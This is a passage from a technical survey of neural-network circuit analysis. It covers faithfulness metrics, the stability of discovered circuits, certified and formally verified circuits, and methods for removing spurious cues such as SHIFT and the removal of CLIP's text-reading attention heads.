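The second check, often called completeness, computes the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which should ideally be 0. If the toy circuit contains only h1, the remainder is h2, which scores 1/5.5 = 0.18. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues could eliminate the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects by ablating only a few features from their circuits, but they had to ablate hundreds of neurons to get the same effect.

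Removing an important unit can have little effect if other units compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer during factual recall increased another layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured such compensation for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. It occurred for many heads in the later layers, but it was incomplete and varied from token to token.

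Two mechanisms can produce the same measurement. Suppose head A adds 3 to a score, but removing A lowers the score by only 2. Head B may be a backup that adds nothing while A is active and adds 1 when A is removed. Or B may be a counterweight that subtracts 1 in response to A's output and stops when A is removed, in which case nothing has replaced A's contribution.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that counterweights already present in the intact model explain much of what looks like repair. On the indirect-object task, the seven heads that followed the paper's predicted relation between ablation and response were all counterweights. An analyst can tell a counterweight from a backup by looking at B in the intact network, where a counterweight is already active. To find backups, the analyst can ablate the main units and then check which other units have become more important.

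### Comparing with random routes

A circuit with most of a model's units may be faithful simply because it is large. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) therefore compared published circuits with random ones. The circuits for identifying indirect objects and for greater-than comparisons were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The circuits for naming parameters and for continuing repeated text were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the model.

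The removal test gave weaker results. Ablating a published circuit did not always do significantly more damage than ablating a random one of the same size, possibly because random ablation also hits parts the model needs for any task. A collapse in performance after removing a route therefore does not show, on its own, that the route matters more than a random one of the same size.

### Tracing again from new examples

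Researchers usually compare circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number of distinct connections across both. Qiu and colleagues used the same ratio for digits. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have an index of 72/128 = 0.56.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated the search on resampled data and found an average of 0.56. They resampled each original dataset 100 times with replacement and used gradient-based estimates to extract circuits from GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They also tried other datasets for the same task and paraphrased prompts.

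| Change | Average Jaccard index | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled examples | 0.561 | 44% |
| Other datasets for the task | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Paraphrasing changed the circuits, but less than resampling did. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers paraphrased the prompts for only two of the three tasks.

The instability begins with the effects of single connections, which vary across inputs. When Méloux and colleagues measured these effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average, and with attribution patching it often exceeded the average. So connections near the cutoff can enter or leave the circuit depending on which examples the analyst uses.

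The settings of the search mattered even more. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each circuit gave a different answer from the model on about a fifth of the inputs, so neither was clearly more faithful. The circuits for the indirect-object task had at most 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on roughly 70% to 80% of inputs, so their low overlap is weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

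Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. But the index also depends on circuit size, so a fixed threshold needs care. For example, a circuit of 50 connections that lies wholly inside one of 100 gets only 0.5. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, and reports an index between 0.53 and 0.83 across random seeds. Yet typically about 90% or more of the smaller circuit in a pair lay inside the larger one, and the overlap was 45 to 243 times that of random circuits of the same sizes.

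*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also compared paraphrasing with resampling. In one Qwen2.5-7B experiment, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions had an index of 0.75. The index was 0.65 to 0.70 for circuits from two halves of the original data and less than 0.05 for random circuits. Rewording an instruction may therefore change the circuit little more than drawing a new sample would, whereas a new sentence template can produce a different circuit, as described earlier.

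More data and better estimates reduce the variation. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracted 20 circuits per class from a vision transformer at each of five sample sizes, and the circuits overlapped steadily more as the sample size rose from 8 images to 128. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces an estimation method called CEAP. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, its circuits overlapped more than those of a standard method and were similarly faithful.

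Researchers have not settled whether different circuits amount to the same mechanism. When *CircuitSteer* resampled its examples, the circuits' connections had an average index of 0.58 or 0.77, depending on the task. But the steering vectors built from those circuits pointed in nearly the same direction and changed behaviour by similar amounts. The method averages over many features, which smooths out differences between circuits.

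*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found much less agreement when it varied the analyst's choices, such as the ablation value, metric and prompts, using only options from published work. The circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size (instability of 0.27 versus 0.42), but their functions were almost uncorrelated. The study covers one model and one task.

### Changing the ablation value

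The table shows how much the ablation value can matter in the toy network. It gives each hidden unit's faithfulness at (1, 0.5) for three ways of replacing the other unit's activation. The second uses activations from the photograph with faded grass, at (1, 0.3). The third uses average activations, taken to be 1 for both units over some set of photographs.

| Replacement | m(∅) | h1 alone | Faithfulness of h1 | h2 alone | Faithfulness of h2 |
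|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Faded grass | 3.9 | 4.5 | 0.38 | 4.9 | 0.63 |
| Average | 5 | 6.5 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

As before, with zeros, h1 supplies most of the score, and with the faded photograph, h2 carries most of the change in grass. With averages, the fully ablated score of 5 is so close to the full score of 5.5 that the ratio means little. Real circuits can produce such values too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model.

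A unit may also never be zero on real inputs. Suppose a unit's activation h always lies between 5 and 6, and a later unit computes ReLU(h − 4). On real inputs the later unit varies only between 1 and 2, but setting h to zero makes the later unit output zero.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which identifies indirect objects. The original study reported a faithfulness of 87% after replacing the activations of whole heads with averages at particular token positions. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score, and the median went well over 100% when the ablation was limited to the circuit's token positions. Scores were lower when the ablation used activations from another prompt instead of averages, or covered every position instead of particular ones. Some combinations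 of these choices gave scores below zero.

Averaging the results before computing a percentage gave a lower score than computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. The percentages for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose true circuit is known because it was compiled from a program. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information and makes the connection seem essential. Three search methods that had appeared to miss part of the true circuit recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit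 was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

When tracing a perturbation, the perturbed run is usually the natural source of replacement values, because the goal is to find what carries the difference between the original and perturbed runs. Repeating the test with averages or zeros as the replacement values shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

### Certified Circuits

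Repeated tracing shows how a circuit varies over the datasets that someone tried. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, seek a guarantee for every dataset within a stated number of edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Their method works with any circuit-finding program:

1. Delete each example at random with probability p_del, and extract a circuit from the rest.
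2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments), and record the share of runs that include each component.
3. Mark a component "in" if this share is above a threshold τ, "out" if the share of runs that exclude it is above τ, and "abstain" otherwise.
4. Keep only the components marked "in".

The number of edits covered by the guarantee is

radius = floor( log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del )

where "floor" means rounding down. For images, Anani and colleagues set τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6. The ratio is 1.17, so the radius is one edit.

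When one photograph is replaced, the random deletion removes it in 60% of runs. In those runs, the same examples remain from the old and new datasets, so the circuit is the same. The replacement can therefore change the share of runs that include a component by at most 40 percentage points. A component included in more than 95% of runs stays above 55%, which is still a majority. When two photographs are replaced, both are deleted in only 36% of runs, so the share could fall to 31%.

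In the experiments, the components were the 3,840 channels at the ends of four groups of layers in a ResNet-101. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, the researchers used 50 photographs to find a circuit. They then set every channel outside the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on photographs of that class. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong.

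| Photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Channels kept, ordinary | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 40% | 34% |

For the class "digital watch", the channels marked "in" responded to watch faces and dials. The certified circuit left out some channels that the ordinary one included, which made it 34% smaller and raised its accuracy by 26%. Many of the omitted channels responded to hands and wrists.

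The threshold contributed to these gains, since a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs beat the ordinary circuit but did clearly worse than the certified one. All 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search because the program can store its scores for each image and reuse them.

### What the certificate covers

Each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that labelled everything "digital watch" would score 1.0 on watches. Choosing the right circuit for a new photograph would require already knowing what it shows, so the accuracy figures do not describe a working classifier that gets 94% of ImageNet-A right. Testing each circuit on other classes would show how often it wrongly applies its own label.

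The comparison also favours high scores because the table shows each method at its most accurate circuit size, and the ImageNet scores come from the same photographs that the researchers used to find the circuits. The gains also depend on the underlying method. When the program ranked channels by activation instead of relevance to the prediction, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 0.20 to 0.36. In a vision transformer, certification changed accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points on any dataset.

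The theorem states that a component marked "in" or "out" keeps that mark after any edit within the radius, but the proof shows only that the majority vote stays the same. A component whose share of the vote falls from 96% to 60% keeps its majority but moves from "in" to "abstain", so it drops out of the circuit. The proof does rule out a change from "in" to "out".

Large radii need a lot of data. On two language tasks with 100 prompts each, the radius reached 42 and 50 edits because the method deleted 99% of the prompts. Each run kept one prompt on average, and 37% of runs kept none, so the guarantee depends partly on what the program returns when it has no data. On images, large radii lowered accuracy with 50 photographs per class but not with 1,000.

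Stability under edits also does not make a cue legitimate. If all 50 photographs of cows show grass, the program will find the grass channel from nearly every random selection, and the method will certify it. If only eight show an udder, a typical run includes about three of them, and the method may abstain on the udder, a core feature. Hands and wrists probably dropped out of the watch circuit because only some of the photographs showed them. Certification can remove cues that appear irregularly, but cues that always accompany the label still require the edited-input tests described in the previous section.

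### Guarantees for every small input change

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, guarantee something different. They take a circuit and prove that it stays close to the full network for every input in a continuous region:

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of a chosen input

To do this, they feed the same input to the full network and to a copy reduced to the circuit, then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs. In the toy network, a circuit containing only h1 differs from the full score by 1 at (1, 0.5), so it passes a test at that point with a tolerance of 1.2. But if each input can move by up to 0.1, h2 can reach 0.9 and the difference can reach 1.8, so the circuit fails.

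Hadad and colleagues removed components one at a time as long as the circuit stayed within the tolerance. One version of the search checked the tolerance on sampled inputs, and the other proved that it held for the whole region. TaxiNet is a set of images for guiding a taxiing aircraft.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
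|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold across the region by construction and needed only a few more components. This is strong evidence that agreement on sampled inputs can break under tiny changes, at least in these small networks.

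The same approach can test a circuit against a range of ablation values. The verifier lets the units outside the circuit take any values they could have on inputs in the region, instead of fixing them at zero or an average. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found with zeros passed this test, as did 33% to 63% of those found with averages.

The method depends on a verifier, so it has the limits on network size described earlier. Anani and colleagues could handle ResNet-101 and GPT-2 Small because they only count how often a component appears. Neither guarantee implies the other. A circuit may be found again after every edit to the dataset and still behave differently from the network when a few pixels change. Even if a circuit matches the network across a whole region, it may be one of several that do.

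Hadad and colleagues also show that removing components one at a time can leave unnecessary ones behind. Suppose two units add 2 and −2 to a score. Removing either one changes the output, so the search keeps both, although removing them together would change nothing. They prove that this cannot happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and they give conditions under which their combined guarantee for inputs and ablation values has this property.

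## Removing or weakening a bad route

An analyst who trusts the trace of a bad route can repair the network in four main ways: ablate some of the route's units, prune connections by setting their weights to zero, retrain selected layers, or train the whole network to amplify perturbations less.

In the toy network, the obvious repair is to delete h2, which carries most of the effect of a background change. This lowers the score's sensitivity to the background from 9 to 3 but raises its sensitivity to shape from 1 to 3, because h2 was cancelling part of the evidence from shape. The table compares this repair with two others. All sensitivities are for the point (1, 0.5).

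| Repair | Sensitivity to shape | Sensitivity to background | Cow on grass (1, 0.5) | Cow on sand (1, 0) | Empty meadow (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 5.5 | 3 | 9 |
| Delete h2 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Prune x2 → h1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Change the weight of h2 → y from 2 to −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Deleting h2 lowers the score for the cow on grass below the threshold of 5, so the analyst would have to lower the threshold. But no threshold can separate the cow on sand from the empty meadow, because both now score 3. Pruning x2 → h2 has the same effect as deleting h2, because h2 would then receive only −x1 and never switch on.

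The last repair works best. Because h2 responds mainly to grass, subtracting it cancels the grass signal that reaches the score through h1. Any threshold between 0 and 3 then classifies all three photographs correctly. Retraining the output weights could find this solution, but only with examples such as cows on sand or empty meadows. If every cow stood on grass and no other photograph showed grass, the original weights would already fit the data.

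| Repair | Cost | Permanence | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate units | No retraining | Easy to undo, or to apply only to some inputs | Removes the units' other functions too |
| Prune connections | One edit to the weights | Lasts unless someone restores the old weights | Leaves the cue's other connections in place |
| Retrain selected layers | Some training, usually with examples that lack the cue | Lasts | The layers may learn the cue again, or a new one |
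| Train against amplification | A full training run, often much slower than usual | Lasts | Often lowers ordinary accuracy |

### SHIFT: removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Sometimes no examples separate the cue from the label. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for this case. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The method has four steps:

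1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data. There were 67.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, using the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is absent.
3. Ablate the features that this person considers irrelevant to the task. There were 55, including some that promoted words associated with women.
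4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the one predicted from gender alone, so 50% means its answers did not depend on gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
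| Restricted to a list of named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The further training used the same biased biographies, yet the classifier did not start using gender again, presumably because the ablation had removed most of the features that represented gender. On average, ablating the features the person chose also worked as well as ablating features chosen with balanced labels. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

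But the researchers had planted the cue themselves, so the experiment does not show that a person would recognise an unexpected one. The method also cannot remove a cue that the autoencoders leave in their error terms.

### Automated versions of SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rated how closely each feature was related to each concept, based on the five texts that activated the feature most and the five tokens that the feature promoted most. On 60 examples, its agreement with human ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had used those examples to improve its instructions, so agreement on new features could be lower. The model often missed real connections, which would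 lead SHIFT to ablate features that the classifier needs.

They used the repair mainly to compare autoencoders, with the score

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For the original SHIFT experiment without further training, this gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The automated repair improved biased classifiers based on both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A single autoencoder of a newer design could be enough, whereas Marks and colleagues had used many throughout the model. The larger model required more ablations, and the researchers found no clear rule for how many to make.

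A faster version chose features with a probe trained to detect gender instead of using the language model. Its results were similar, but it requires someone to know the cue and label it in advance, which SHIFT was meant to avoid.

An autoencoder can also miss the cue, since each one captures only some of the features in a model's activations. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined several, either by averaging the outputs of autoencoders with different random starting weights or by training each new autoencoder on the error left by the previous ones. These combinations could remove spurious correlations better than a single autoencoder. However, averaging can produce several copies of the same feature, and anyone repairing the model would have to find them all.

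The largest model in both studies was Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, so neither shows how well SHIFT works on the much larger models that companies deploy.

### Pruning connections by the information they carry

SHIFT selects units by their effect on the output. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested whether one could choose connections to prune simply by observing how much information they carry about a protected attribute, such as sex. They define the flow of information about an attribute M through a unit V as

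F(V) = max over S of I(M; V | S)

where S is any set of units in the same layer and I(M; V | S) is the number of bits that V adds about M for someone who already knows S. The sets matter because two units may reveal the attribute only together. For example, if one unit holds the result of a coin toss and another records whether that result matches M, neither reveals M alone. The flow along a connection is the flow through the unit it leaves, multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

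To estimate the flow, Venkatesh and colleagues trained small classifiers to guess the attribute from the activations. If both values of the attribute are equally common and a classifier guesses correctly with probability a, the activations carry at least

1 + a·log₂(a) + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a)

bits about it. A classifier that is right 80% of the time therefore shows that they carry at least 0.28 bits.

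The researchers then removed connections one at a time from small networks, some trained on artificial data and others on census records to predict high income. Removing connections with larger flows about the protected attribute tended to reduce bias more, measured by how much the network's answers revealed the attribute. Removing those with larger flows about the correct label tended to reduce accuracy more. But straight-line fits left much of the variation unexplained, and they were very poor for a network with five hidden layers trained on MNIST.

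The flows were more useful for choosing several connections or units at once. On the artificial data, Venkatesh and colleagues gradually weakened the ones that carried the most information about the attribute relative to the label. This reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by only 2. On the census data, the same strategy gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than random pruning, and weakening whole units worked better than weakening single connections.

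Flow is measured without changing the network, so it can't predict every effect of removing part of it. The imaginary third hidden unit described earlier, which detects grass but has an output weight of zero, would have a large flow, but removing it would have no effect. Removing something with no flow can also have an effect. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(M + W), where M is 0 or 1 and W is an unrelated value of 0 or −2. The unit outputs M when W is 0 and outputs 0 when W is −2. W carries no information about M, but removing it would make the unit output M every time.

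### Training units to be less sensitive

To reduce fragility, the natural target is a unit whose activation changes too much under attack. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* measures a unit's sensitivity as the average absolute difference between its activations on original and attacked images. By this measure, h2 in the toy network is three times as sensitive as h1 to a change in the background.

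The paper tested turning such units down by multiplying the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of channels in a VG​G-16 trained on CIFAR-10 by a factor below 1. At 0.95, the network resisted attacks better than when the same number of other channels were turned down, with similar accuracy on ordinary images. At about 0.7, it could no longer classify ordinary images, whereas turning down the other channels had little effect. The sensitive channels therefore also carry evidence that the network needs.

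The paper's own method instead trains these channels to respond similarly to original and attacked images. The paper reports that this gives better robustness than adversarial training (training on attacked images). Adversarial training also reduces sensitivity throughout the network. In the VGG-16, it raised accuracy under a strong attack from 0.1% to 37.2% and accuracy on the noisiest images from 39.9% to 79.5%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 91.1% to 85.1%. Adversarial training is slow because it computes a new attack for each batch of training images, often in ten or more steps.

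A cheaper option is to penalise amplification directly by adding a term to the training loss:

loss + λ · (sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian)

At (1, 0.5), the toy network's squared sensitivities sum to 1² + 9² = 82. Deleting h2 lowers the sum to 18, and changing the output weight of h2 to −1 lowers it to 16. But the sum would also be 16 if the network had a sensitivity of 0 to shape and 4 to grass. Penalizing this sum can make a network less fragile, but it does not distinguish a core feature from a spurious one.

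*Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (Fidel, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) combined a Jacobian penalty with a penalty on the sensitivity of individual neurons. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) instead measured how strongly each neuron's output affects the network's output. Training with a penalty on this effect was nearly as fast as ordinary training, but the resulting networks were less robust than the best available.

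Small activations are not enough to make a network robust. *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory* (2023) finds that a Jacobian penalty also shrinks channel activations, and presents this as a counterexample to an earlier claim that suppressing channels generally makes networks robust.

### Removing the heads that read pasted text

CLIP models match images with text, and people use them to classify photographs by comparing each one with a list of labels. If someone pastes the word "Goose" onto a photograph of a cat, CLIP may label it a goose. The model is relying on a spurious correlation between the written word and the label, which anyone can exploit in an attack by adding the word.

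*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to attention heads in the second half of the network. These heads copy information about text into the class token, the position from which CLIP computes its summary of the image. The method ranks heads by the share of their attention to image patches that falls on text. It then removes them one by one, skipping any whose removal doesn't help, and stops before accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by 1 percentage point.

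In five CLIP models, the method removed between 8 of 144 attention heads and 29 of 288. Accuracy on photographs with pasted words rose by 17 to 22 percentage points. In a medical version of CLIP, false labels typed onto images had lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it back to 81.4%.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for such heads without labelled photographs. They broke down each head's output into features and compared the images that activated each feature. Images that activate a feature for Siamese cats look alike, but those that activate a feature for a written word may share only the lettering. Heads whose features responded to unusually dissimilar images were therefore likely to respond to text.

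They also tested a version that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on photographs without text. The table shows average accuracy over five CLIP models. The last three columns show accuracy on sets of photographs with misleading handwritten notes.

| Repair | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
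| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads found without labels | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Same heads, suppressed only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

Suppressing heads only when needed recovered most of the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs but provided less protection. The largest gain over Dyslexify was on Disentangling, which has only 180 photographs.

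Hufe and colleagues tested a simpler repair on photographs with pasted words, using a text detector to find the words and then blurring them. This gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify in all five models (79.6% against 68.8% in one of them). The detector has to run on every image, whereas removing heads adds no work after the initial search. But removing heads protects only the class token, so systems that also use CLIP's other positions can still receive the misleading text.

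### The best place to edit may be elsewhere

All these repairs act on parts that tracing or another measurement singled out. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing identifies the best place to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completed correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject and measured how much restoring the original MLP activations around each layer helped recover the correct answer. They then used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer, to replace the fact with a false one.

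Tracing results barely predicted where edits would work best. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between how much restoration helped and how well the edit worked was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But that can't be the whole reason, because tracing still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Labiosa and colleagues' repairs failed at the layers their diagnostics had flagged, which also suggests that such diagnostics are a poor guide to where to edit.

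Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at other layers. In their view, tracing is still a valid way to find where the model carries a fact, but that need not be the best place to change it. Earlier tracing had also helped identify which word position to edit, but not which layer.

Another reply is that inserting a false fact is different from removing a bad cue. An edit can insert a new fact at many layers, but a repair stops a cue from affecting the output only if it blocks or cancels every route that carries the cue. SHIFT and the removal of text-reading heads show that edits to traced parts can work. Showing that tracing made the difference also requires testing equally large edits elsewhere. The ablation of background features on Waterbirds, described earlier, did better than such a control.

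### Checks after a repair

A repair may stop only the attack used to develop it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several additions to adversarial training, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They include CAS and CIFS, two methods from 2021 that suppress vulnerable channels, and A3, the paper's own method, which rescales channels. The attacks are PGD-20, which takes 20 gradient steps, and AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

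| Training | No attack | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| With CAS | 82.5% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| With CIFS | 80.6% | 51.3% | 43.7% |
| With A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

CAS and CIFS seem to help against PGD-20 but make the network slightly worse under AutoAttack. A3's advantage shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.0. The analyst should also try attacks designed for the repaired network. Hufe and colleagues considered such attacks infeasible for pasted text because there is no gradient to follow, but an attacker could still try many words, fonts and positions.

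Blocking one route can make a network rely more on another. When Venkatesh and colleagues pruned the connections that carried the most information about the correct label, accuracy on the artificial data at first held steady while bias rose. They suggest that other connections, which carried more information about the protected attribute, had compensated. After removing a cow classifier's reliance on grass, an analyst should therefore also test whether it relies on fences, barns or other likely cues.

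Repairs with the same average accuracy can differ in worst-group accuracy. In the SHIFT experiment, the features chosen by a person and those chosen with balanced data gave the same average accuracy, but the person's choices did 13 points better on the worst group.

The check on ordinary accuracy should cover everything the network is used for. Dyslexify barely changed how well CLIP recognised objects in ordinary photographs, but it lowered accuracy at reading words by 8 to 30 percentage points. That loss is acceptable in a model that examines skin lesions but not in one that has to read road signs.
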